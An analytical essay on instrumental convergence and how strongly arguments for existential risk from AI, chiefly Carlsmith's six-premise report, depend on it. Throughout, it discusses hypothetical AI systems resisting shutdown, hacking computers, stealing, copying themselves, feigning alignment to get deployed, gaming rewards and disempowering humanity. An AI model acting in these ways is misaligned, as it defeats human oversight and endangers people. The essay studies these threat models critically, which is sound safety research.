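# How much instrumental convergence do premise-by-premise arguments for AI risk need?

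## Instrumental convergence and arguments built from premises

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as power, resources and survival, serve a very wide range of final goals, and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. The thesis matters for artificial intelligence because it seems to allow a prediction about machines whose goals nobody knows in detail. If power helps with almost any goal, an AI system with a faulty goal may try to take power from people, whatever the fault is.

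Several arguments that AI endangers humanity as a whole use instrumental convergence as a step. The best known is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Its six premises run from the feasibility of building powerful AI agents to the claim that losing control to them would be a catastrophe. Some writers state instrumental convergence much more strongly than others, though, and readers often cannot tell how strong a version a given conclusion depends on.

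### Catastrophe from misaligned AI

The catastrophe is existential, a term Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defined existential catastrophe in 2020 as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith explains it loosely as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is disempowerment, in which roughly all humans permanently lose control over their future, even if they go on living. Carlsmith thinks disempowerment would very probably count as an existential catastrophe if AI systems forced it on humanity, but leaves open that people might one day choose, with full knowledge, to share power with machines.

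Published estimates do not all refer to the same event. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction, while Carlsmith's figures also cover disempowerment. In September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

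"Misaligned" also has a narrower meaning than "harmful". Carlsmith uses the word only for unintended behaviour caused by problems with a system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it mispredicts a share price has made a mistake, but its objective is still the one its designers intended. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

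Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten anyone's long-term future. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that is supposed to supply electricity to two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them in certain storms. People might suffer badly, but the harm would have a limit. The case becomes more worrying if the system also breaks into other computers to work out better ways of supplying its favoured town, or resists engineers who try to take the grid away from it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable system that seeks power would also work against the people trying to contain it.

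### How a premise-by-premise argument works

A premise-by-premise argument breaks a large claim into smaller ones that lead to it in order. The author gives each premise a probability and multiplies the probabilities. Each probability after the first must be a conditional probability, which is the probability of that premise if the earlier ones are true.

Take an argument with two premises:

1. Companies will build AI agents that plan and strategise better than people do.
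2. Some of those agents will permanently take control from humanity.

Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 50%. That person then imagines a world in which companies have built such agents, and gives the second premise 40% in that world. The probability that both are true is half of 40%, or 20%. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

P(1 and 2) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

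People can easily forget that the second premise's probability is conditional on the first. Agents that nobody builds cannot take control of anything, so without assuming the first premise, the second has a probability of only 20%. Multiplying 50% by 20% would count the doubt about the first premise twice and give 10%, half the right answer.

These probabilities are degrees of confidence, not measured frequencies. Carlsmith calls the figures in the 2021 report subjective and unstable, and offers them mainly so that people can disagree productively. The format helps readers who disagree about the danger find out whether they disagree about what companies will build or about how the resulting systems will behave. It also shows how much revising one premise changes the total. If the 40% in the example falls to 10%, the total falls from 20% to 5%. The product covers only catastrophes that arrive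 by this route, so a complete estimate would have to add the probability of any others.

Most such arguments include a power-seeking premise, which is that some AI systems will seek power over humans. Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for believing it, but is not enough on its own to support the conclusion that AI will cause a catastrophe. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that two further premises are needed. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy an agent, that training has removed its default tendencies. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities that values power as a means would be catastrophically dangerous. A person could accept that power is useful for nearly every goal and still reject either of these premises.

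### From what would help to what agents will do

The forerunner of the thesis is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, posted online in 2007 and published in conference proceedings in 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources.

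Omohundro often uses the example of a robot that cares only about chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) told AI researchers that such a robot will act strongly to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more games. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that it will break into computers to get more computing power and rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors. The conclusion depends on the robot having no other goals. Its utility function, the numerical score it tries to maximize, rewards winning games and gives no negative weight to theft or murder.

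Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the thesis its name and the wording that later authors quote. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls certain instrumental values convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

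Bostrom discusses five such values:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unchanged: an agent that comes to want something else will stop working for what it wants now.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning tends to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
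- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project.

The list does not include power as such. Tarsney notes that the concept plays little explicit part in either Omohundro's 2008 paper or Bostrom's, and that later researchers added it. Adding it is natural, since most of the listed items make an agent better able to get what it wants. Carlsmith remarks that power is useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition.

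Bostrom's sentence moves from what would help an agent achieve its goal, such as having more resources, to what agents will do, and joins the two with the word "implying". That inference needs support, because an agent can fail to pursue something that would help it. The agent may not notice that the thing would help. Bostrom addresses this by concentrating on superintelligent agents, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. The drawbacks of pursuing it may also outweigh the benefits. Bostrom accepts this, and observes that an agent may do better to leave resources alone if it has no easy way to gather them or is surrounded by rivals of similar strength. The agent may also have other goals that count against pursuing it.

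In Bostrom's paper, the thesis is strongest for what he calls a singleton, in this case a superintelligence with no serious rivals or opposition. Such an agent might have to give up so little to gather resources that even a tiny benefit would justify gathering more. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck its count, provided that it didn't have to give up anything that mattered to it. Bostrom doesn't claim as much for an agent with competitors, and says that strategic considerations may qualify the thesis in important ways there.

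### Three readings of the thesis

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the claims that Bostrom's sentence combines and adds a stronger one. He calls the three claims Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Applied to power and given plainer names, they are as follows.

- The usefulness claim: power would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
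- The pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents would in fact be likely to pursue power.
- The catastrophic pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad illustrates the differences with money. It is useful to nearly everyone because it helps with most of the things people want. Most people, Thorstad included, also pursue it, but few rob banks to get it. Thorstad could use the cash but would not rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people seek total and permanent control over humanity. Many would expect to fail, but Thorstad thinks most also find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

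Omohundro's chess robot has the same reason to want money as Thorstad, but it does rob banks, because it has no competing concerns. How far the usefulness of money leads to theft thus depends a great deal on what else an agent values. Circumstances matter too. Carlsmith points out that for most people it makes little sense to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, yet most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for the same amount. People in the two cases can have identical values and find the money equally useful, but they differ in how much they must give up to get it.

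The catastrophic pursuit claim concerns what agents would attempt. The words "if they succeeded" leave open whether they could succeed, so an argument for catastrophe has to establish that separately. The claim also covers a wide range of agents, while a power-seeking premise may cover only some of the systems that companies deploy. Such a premise could be true even if the general claim about intelligent agents were false, for example because the methods developers use happen to produce systems that are unusually prone to seek power.

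Writers also disagree about which reading to call instrumental convergence. Thorstad finds that many later statements of the thesis contain only the usefulness claim, and that the writers then assume or argue that pursuit follows. Carlsmith's version is about advanced systems that already plan in pursuit of problematic objectives, and it holds that their misbehaviour will by default include seeking power. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical hypothesis with possible exceptions. The grid system, for instance, might plan carefully to supply one town and never consider plans that involve gaining power. In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that people often leave the idea too vague, as some of Carlsmith's own earlier work did.

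The question here is how much instrumental convergence an argument for catastrophe has to assume. Answering it means identifying which of the three readings the argument uses and how far its conclusion weakens if only a weaker reading holds. Whether instrumental convergence is true is a separate dispute. Tarsney, for example, concludes that the claim about power contains at least an element of truth but may be of limited use for predicting behaviour.

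The two-premise example shows why the second part of that question has no automatic answer. Suppose someone gave the second premise 40% because they accepted the catastrophic pursuit claim, and then came to believe only the usefulness claim. They would lose their reason for the 40%, but logic alone wouldn't determine a new figure. It might drop to 10% or almost nothing, or stay close to 40% if they had other reasons to think that the agents companies build would take control.

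Writers differ on how much instrumental convergence the argument for AI risk needs. Thorstad thinks it needs the catastrophic pursuit claim, and that the leading defences of that claim do not establish it. Carlsmith argues in a later essay that "only very weak forms" of instrumental convergence are necessary if an AI system can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. A slight tendency to seek power might also be enough if companies deploy a great many systems because, as Carlsmith mentions in his 2021 report, enough separate failures could leave humans disempowered. Others argue that the stakes may justify action even when the probability is small. Gowers, for example, calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of a world population of over eight billion. Some arguments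 for catastrophe do not need instrumental convergence, because the dangers they describe do not depend on AI systems seeking power as a means to their goals.

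## Carlsmith's six premises and where power-seeking enters them

Carlsmith wrote the 2021 report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and later cut it to less than half its length for the Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism*. The premises all concern the period up to 2070, a date Carlsmith chose to remind readers that many of them should live to see the premises confirmed or refuted.

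The table gives the premises in shortened form, with the probabilities Carlsmith assigned in April 2021. The last column gives the running product of these conditional probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways when in use than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway. | 40% | 21% |
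| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all humans. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith states instrumental convergence separately from his six premises, as a reason for believing premise 3. He also had it in mind when he defined the systems that the premises are about. Premises 3, 4 and 5 mention power-seeking, but none of them is a claim about how useful power is or how many kinds of agent would pursue it.

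### A definition made for the argument

The letters in "APS" stand for three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness: its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would result from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real world.

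A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use that prediction in its planning. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, then head of the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that strategic awareness doesn't matter much from humanity's point of view. Carlsmith replied that the instrumental convergence argument depends on strategic awareness, and that he had "crafted" the concept for that purpose. He added that the same argument is ultimately why he cares about agentic planning.

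The definition closes part of the gap in Bostrom's inference, because an APS system can notice that power would help it and makes plans based on what it knows.

This moves some of the doubt to the first two premises, because the argument no longer covers AI systems that plan in a more limited way. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith calls such systems "sphexish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. He also mentions squirrels, which hide nuts for the winter but may not take other steps that would help them survive it. If AI systems like these can do most valuable work, companies would have little reason to build APS systems, so instrumental convergence could be true of every APS system and still matter little.

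Carlsmith admits that people could switch between a loose and a strict sense of planning without noticing. A system might plan well enough to count towards premise 1, but not consistently enough for anyone to predict power-seeking from its objectives. He says this is one of the parts of the argument where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

Carlsmith based his estimate for premise 1 mainly on other people's forecasts. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's model, which used the human brain as its reference point, put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. AI experts in 2017 gave inconsistent answers. Their median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording, but they gave only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour. Carlsmith settled on 65%. Treating premise 1 as certain now would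 raise his overall estimate only from about 5% to about 8%.

Carlsmith gives premise 2 a probability of 80%, mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful. Running a company or a military campaign, for example, means choosing actions for their effects in a complicated world. He uses "incentive" broadly, to include cases where the cheapest way to build a capable system happens to produce an APS system. In this sense, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables if those are the cheapest to make, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

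The remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that specialised systems will do the work without together forming an APS system. Several simple systems can form one, however. Carlsmith imagines one program that proposes business plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, and a third that predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. None of these programs has the goal of running the company, but together they plan strategically for its success.

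### From a faulty objective to power-seeking

Carlsmith calls a system fully PS-aligned (PS stands for "power-seeking") if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. Tampering with the system's internals doesn't count. A soldier can likewise be loyal even if brain surgery could change that.

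Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is that an APS system will, by default, be less than fully PS-aligned if it sometimes plans in pursuit of a problematic objective. Read strictly, this means only that some possible input would lead the system to seek power, and the system might never receive that input.

In a talk at Harvard in March 2022, Carlsmith put the thesis more strongly, saying that misaligned behaviour on some inputs strongly suggests misaligned power-seeking on those same inputs. The report's wording implies that the faulty grid system that cuts off one of two towns in certain storms would probably seek power in some conceivable situation, while the talk's wording implies that it would probably do so during those storms.

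Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith spells out the prediction he needs. He says we should expect a system to seek power by default when it is planning in pursuit of a problematic objective, seeking power in that situation would promote the objective, and the system's model puts it in a position to recognise this.

The condition that power would promote the objective applies the usefulness claim to one system in one situation. The whole prediction is a restricted form of the pursuit claim. It covers only APS systems with faulty objectives and sets no minimum on how much power they would seek, so it is much weaker than the catastrophic pursuit claim.

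Carlsmith offers an OpenAI experiment as a rudimentary example. Two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but didn't directly reward either team for handling the objects. The hiders still learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away.

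This shows that agents can learn to control resources merely because doing so helps them with something else. It is weak evidence about APS systems, as Carlsmith partly acknowledges. The environment was very simple, nobody knows how much planning the agents did, and their trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

Developers of advanced systems would presumably try to prevent unintended power-seeking. Training might produce a system that never considers plans involving it, even if the system's objective has other faults. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks it would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep ignoring a way to achieve its objective that it can see.

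Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of the report, offered the human parallel that people rarely consider murder, perhaps because others have taught them not to. Carlsmith replies that murder usually doesn't promote people's objectives, since they object to it and have many other reasons to avoid it. Where it would consistently promote them, as it might for a sociopath in a violent and lawless place, he expects people to consider it much more often. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how well training would work on a system that really would promote its objectives by gaining power.

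### The inputs a system will actually receive

Premise 3 uses a less demanding standard than full PS-alignment. A system is practically PS-aligned if it doesn't seek power in unintended ways on any of the inputs it will actually receive. A system with a badly flawed objective can meet this standard if it never encounters a situation where it would seek power.

Carlsmith divides achieving this into two tasks. Designers have to make the system behave well on some set of inputs, and they and other decision-makers have to restrict it to that set. The larger the set, the less they need to control what the system encounters. They can work on the system's objectives, limit its capabilities, or change the options and incentives it faces.

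He compares the last of these to hiring Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Bob doesn't need to care about his employer's profits. The employer pays him for his work and gives him no access to the company bank account, while the law discourages him from stealing. If Bob were a better hacker, or better at avoiding detection, these precautions might fail.

Practical PS-alignment therefore depends on a system's circumstances as well as its goals. The same system might be practically PS-aligned at a company that monitors it closely but practically PS-misaligned at one that gives it access to all the company's systems.

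Circumstances can also change after deployment. Carlsmith imagines scientists who engineer chimpanzees cleverer than humans and get them to design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees may cooperate sincerely in the laboratory. But people who want cures, profits or military dominance would give them more and more influence. It would be unsurprising if the chimpanzees, still wanting the same things, eventually came across chances to get more food by seizing power.

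So someone can accept instrumental convergence and still doubt premise 3. Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, yet he gives premise 3 a probability of only 40%.

His case for difficulty begins with how developers shape objectives. Developers often reward a stand-in for what they want. When one system was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A system can also learn the wrong objective from a good measure. If every exit in its training mazes has a green arrow, it may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits. Developers may not understand a system well enough to notice the fault, and a strategically aware system could have reasons to hide it.

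However, Carlsmith thinks that strong selection against observable power-seeking during training may do a lot to prevent power-seeking, if people keep a realistic degree of control over the system's capabilities and circumstances.

Premise 3 is also open to doubt because it is comparative. It requires safe systems to be much harder to build than unsafe systems that look attractive to deploy. If every unsafe system conspicuously failed its tests, developers would not want to deploy any of them, and premise 3 would be false even if nobody had worked out how to build a safe system.

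A system might look attractive to deploy because it is pretending to be aligned. Carlsmith considers this a possible but fairly specific scenario, since the system would have to benefit from being deployed and avoid detection. Developers might also overestimate their control over a very profitable system, or knowingly take the risk because competitors are close behind.

Premise 3 requires very little power-seeking from any one system. One instance on one real input is enough to make a system practically PS-misaligned, even if that instance isn't especially harmful. Garfinkel's example is a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise remains open to human instruction. Premise 3 also doesn't specify what share of deployed systems will seek power, because it concerns which kind of system is easier to build.

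Other readers also find instrumental convergence here. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad says the defence of the difficulty premise appeals to how hard it is to identify useful goals for which power would not be valuable. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* takes premise 3 to rest on a stronger claim, that for a system with a rich enough model of the world, the vast majority of objectives make misaligned power-seeking part of the best course of action.

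Carlsmith told the reviewer that the summary as a whole was basically in line with what he meant, but his own formulation includes no claim about the vast majority of possible objectives. The reviewer found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument.

A reader who agrees with the reviewer should lower the 40% for premise 3. That alone is no reason to lower the figures for premises 4 and 5, which already assume that premise 3 is true. Those figures should fall only if the reader also doubts that the power-seeking would be serious, for example because they expect AI systems to seek power in petty ways that do little harm.

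### "Some" systems and a trillion dollars

Premise 4 concerns what deployed systems will do. Its damage threshold, $1 trillion in 2021 dollars, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the $770 billion Carlsmith gives for the Chernobyl disaster.

The word "some" makes the premise much narrower than a general claim about intelligent agents. It could be true even if 99 out of 100 APS systems never sought power in unintended ways, as long as the rest did enough damage. The damage is also counted collectively, so one system could cause all of it, or a thousand unconnected systems could each cause a little over a billion dollars' worth.

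Premise 4 therefore needs the pursuit claim to hold for only a minority of deployed systems, in circumstances they actually encounter. None of them has to want control over humanity. It would be enough for them to steal money, copy themselves onto other computers or resist shutdown, if the damage added up. The police robot, which counts toward premise 3, would contribute almost nothing to premise 4.

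Carlsmith gives this premise a 65% probability. If premise 3 is true, people are probably building systems that are tempting to deploy and that would seek power once deployed. Some developers are less cautious than others, and they put pressure on the rest. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination, partly because of the world's record on climate change.

The other 35% comes mostly from the ways people and their institutions might prevent such damage. Smaller failures, which he calls warning shots, would probably come first and might prompt an adequate response. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. His only reason that concerns the systems themselves is that their capabilities and the time horizons of their objectives might be limited.

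### What "in aggregate" allows

Premise 5 can come true in two ways. One system might take control by itself. It would have to seek power to a catastrophic degree, but one such system would be enough, so the catastrophic pursuit claim need not hold for a wide range of agents. Alternatively, many systems might each take a limited amount of power until humans have too little left to recover. The catastrophic pursuit claim could then be false of every system, because none would need to attempt anything that would disempower humanity if it succeeded.

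Carlsmith includes the second possibility deliberately. He points out that no single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still disempowered relative to humans. Premise 5 is about whether humans have lost control, either to one AI system or to many competing ones.

But "in aggregate" does not mean that a few systems seeking power in minor ways would be enough. Carlsmith calls the human position tenuous in a world where basically all of the most capable APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and drive most scientific, technological and economic growth. "Basically all" is far more than the "some" in premise 4.

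If each system seeks only a little power, a great many systems probably have to do so, or the ones that do must already run much of the economy. Power-seeking could become that common if developers share methods that produce the same fault everywhere. If the fault is rare, people could use well-behaved systems to help contain the others.

Counting systems is difficult because Carlsmith allows a single APS system to consist of many smaller ones. Open Philanthropy's reviewer pointed out that a fully automated corporation might qualify. Its power-seeking could emerge from how its parts interact, even if no part sought power separately. "Some systems" could then mean a handful of firms or the thousands of programs inside them. Carlsmith agreed that the difference might matter. He noted that Google is an agent in some sense, but that treating it as a very large human would lead to wrong predictions.

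Premise 5 also requires the disempowerment to be permanent, so the systems must keep the power they gain. Carlsmith suggests that a system with short-term objectives is more likely to give up a form of power when it has finished using it. A system with long-term objectives has more reason to keep it. Many brief, unrelated grabs for power could satisfy premise 4 and still leave humans able to recover.

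Carlsmith notes, however, that an AI system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. When the reviewer asked what disempowerment would look like, Carlsmith replied that it includes cases where humans are not persecuted but lack the resources and opportunities to pursue their ends, especially on a cosmic scale.

Carlsmith gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is far less than the loss of all human control. An AI system that seeks power may not get it. It may need computing resources, money or laboratories that people can monitor, and it will face whatever defences exist by then, including other AI systems. Serious accidents might also provoke a strong response, as nuclear accidents did. However, if power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have failed to prevent the problem once, and rapid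 progress or competition could make correction harder.

Soares thinks few AI systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to connect the two outcomes more closely. This revision would raise the estimate without assuming a stronger tendency to seek power, since Soares's point is about what the systems could do.

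Premise 6 doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. It could be false if the systems that took over went on to create a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent beings come to share the right values. Carlsmith doubts this, arguing that an AI system programmed to lose at chess would not begin to see that it ought to win as it became more intelligent. He gives the premise a probability of 95%, but says he hasn't thought about it very much.

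### The total and the three-premise version

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking that don't fit the premises exactly, such as one caused by a system that nobody meant to deploy. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

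In May 2022, he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note didn't include revised figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell from it whether he had come to think power-seeking more likely or had changed his mind about something else, such as when APS systems will arrive.

In an appendix to the report, Carlsmith reduces the argument to three premises, partly to check whether the number of steps was distorting the result. Soares also raised this concern.

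1. By 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. It will be much more difficult to build practically PS-aligned APS systems than practically PS-misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy: 35%.
3. Deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that constitutes an existential catastrophe: 20%.

The product is 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The difficulty premise gets 35% here and 40% in the longer version because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. Without such incentives, he explains, fewer systems would be attractive enough to deploy. His figures imply how much difference this makes. If *x* is the probability of the difficulty premise when incentives are weak, then

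0.35 = (0.8 × 0.4) + (0.2 × *x*)

and *x* is 0.15. A lack of strong incentives would thus cut the probability from 40% to 15%, even though the systems' tendency to seek power might be exactly the same.

The last premise combines premises 4, 5 and 6 of the longer argument. Carlsmith's probabilities for those three multiply to about 25%, slightly more than the 20% he gives the combined premise. The combined premise omits the trillion-dollar threshold and the words "some" and "in aggregate", but it still refers to "systems" in the plural and sets no minimum on what each must attempt. Like the longer argument, it therefore allows for disempowerment by many systems that each seek only a limited amount of power.

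## How other versions of the argument state the power-seeking premise

Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to support one of his premises, not as a premise itself. Most writers who restate the argument do something similar, but their wordings of the power-seeking premise differ greatly. An AI system that took some extra computing power without permission would satisfy one version and fall far short of another.

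The versions differ in whether instrumental convergence is a premise or a reason given for one, which of the three readings the author states, how many agents the step covers, and how much power those agents seek.

### From "useful" to "might expect"

Bostrom's statement of the thesis covers both usefulness and pursuit. Several later authors define instrumental convergence by usefulness alone and bring in behaviour afterwards.

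Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the argument the Problem of Power-Seeking. They organise it around four questions instead of numbered premises: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could lead to catastrophe, and why people would build such systems anyway. Instrumental convergence is the standard answer to the first question.

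They describe subgoals such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown as "useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals". A system that wants to prove theorems, for example, could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. They don't say "all" goals, because money is little help to a system whose goal is to do nothing. In a separate sentence, they write that, given the instrumental convergence thesis, we "might expect" sufficiently advanced goal-directed systems to pursue these subgoals. They address how much power systems might seek only later, when they consider what would happen if AI systems sought power on a large scale and competed with people for resources.

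Bales and colleagues also explain how the thesis could be true but irrelevant. Its relevance depends on whether power would help with the goals that future systems actually have, and human intentions, training materials and technical limits will all constrain those goals. Even a proof that power helps with 99% of conceivable goals wouldn't show whether it helps with the few that developers end up giving their systems.

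Thorstad quotes a similar definition from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whose chapter *Deceit and Power* is in the same Oxford collection as Carlsmith's shorter version. They define instrumental convergence as the claim that goals like survival and resource acquisition are "instrumentally useful for achieving almost any final goal". "Almost any" is broader than "a wide variety", but both phrases describe only the range of final goals for which power is useful. They leave open how many agents will seek power because it is useful, and how far those agents will go.

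*Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, infers behaviour from usefulness much more confidently. It defines instrumental convergence as the usefulness of dangerous strategies for "the vast majority of possible terminal goals", then treats a superintelligence's behaviour as relatively easy to predict. The page compares such systems to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel at some point.

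The comparison supports the claim that a system would pursue resources, since drivers who need fuel generally stop for it. It gives less support to claims about how much the system would pursue, because drivers fill one tank and pay for it. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that this pursuit would lead to catastrophe because the system, though it would have no wish to harm people, wouldn't care enough about them to hold back.

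### "Some" systems will seek power

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, divides the argument into four parts, which correspond roughly to Carlsmith's six premises:

- Preconditions: sufficiently capable systems will arrive in the not-too-distant future. This covers much the same ground as Carlsmith's premises 1 and 2.
- Misalignment: some of them will develop goals that conflict with human goals. This is close to premise 3, although Carlsmith's premise is about how hard it is to build safe systems.
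- Power-seeking: some of these misaligned systems "will seek power in order to achieve their goals". This corresponds to premise 4.
- Existential consequences: the power-seeking will disempower humanity, and this will be an existential catastrophe. This combines premises 5 and 6.

Hadshar's power-seeking step is the pursuit claim, limited to some misaligned systems. It also specifies that these systems seek power "in order to achieve their goals", so a system that valued power for its own sake, perhaps because its trainers had rewarded it for gaining power, would not clearly count.

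Hadshar's version of the premise sets no minimum amount of power. A single system that took some extra computing time could make it true, whereas Carlsmith's premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage. The step from power-seeking to disempowerment is therefore larger in Hadshar's argument than in Carlsmith's premise 5, which concerns how likely disempowerment is once AI systems have already done enormous damage.

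Thorstad reproduces the fourth premise of Carlsmith's shorter version, published in 2025, as "Some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways." This wording replaces the 2021 report's trillion-dollar threshold with the vaguer "high-impact". It also replaces "practically PS-misaligned" with "misaligned". The 2021 term means that the system will seek power in unintended ways on inputs it actually receives.

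That second change matters a lot if taken literally. Carlsmith's faulty grid system, which cuts off one of two towns in certain storms, is misaligned even if it never seeks power. If "misaligned" covers systems like that, premise 4 needs a reason why some of them would go on to seek power over people.

Carlsmith probably didn't intend the change. The abstract of the 2021 report already has the short wording, and Carlsmith defines the narrower term later in that report. In the conclusion of the shorter version, Carlsmith again uses the narrower meaning, describing the difficulty as ensuring that AI systems "don't seek power over humans in unintended ways". But a reader who sees only the list of premises could easily assign a probability to the broader claim.

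### Systems that try to take over

The philosopher Leonard Dung published an argument in 2024 that Thorstad cites as a relative of Carlsmith's. It has five premises and concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In outline:

1. Humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If so, someone will build such AI.
3. If so, some of it will be misaligned.
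4. If so, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If so, it will succeed by 2100.

Dung supports premise 4 mainly by appealing to instrumental convergence. Dung defines that thesis in terms of usefulness, as Bales and colleagues do, but premise 4 is about an attempt to take all control from humanity. It involves the same amount of power as the catastrophic pursuit claim but far fewer agents, because one system is enough.

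To argue that an AI would try to disempower humanity, and not just that doing so would be useful to it, Dung assumes that the AI optimises for its final goals. Such a system will make the attempt if it believes it can succeed, believes this would help, and expects to gain more than it loses as measured by its own goals. For a system that wants only paperclips, the main loss is the resources it would use on the takeover instead of on paperclips, but the loss could be enormous for a system that also cares about people.

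Dung's premise 5 is almost true by definition, because Dung calls a system capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. The question of whether human defences would hold, which falls under premise 5 in Carlsmith's argument, therefore falls under premise 1 in Dung's. A reader who thinks governments could stop a hostile AI should give Dung's premise 1 a lower probability, even if they expect extremely capable systems soon.

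The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Soares led when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, words the premise most strongly. *The Problem*, published by MIRI, argues that a superintelligence whose goals are unrelated to humans "will generally want to maximize its control over the future". MIRI says we can predict this without knowing which goals a system will have, because it holds for a wide variety of goals. Instrumental convergence is therefore part of the power-seeking step in this version.

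MIRI describes three ways such a system could cause human extinction. It could use the matter and energy that people need to live. It could remove humans because they might build a rival superintelligence with different goals. Or, even if it was too powerful to regard people as a threat, it could expand its machinery so quickly that waste heat and pollution made the Earth uninhabitable. In the last case, people would die as a side effect of the system's growth, without it ever seeking power over them.

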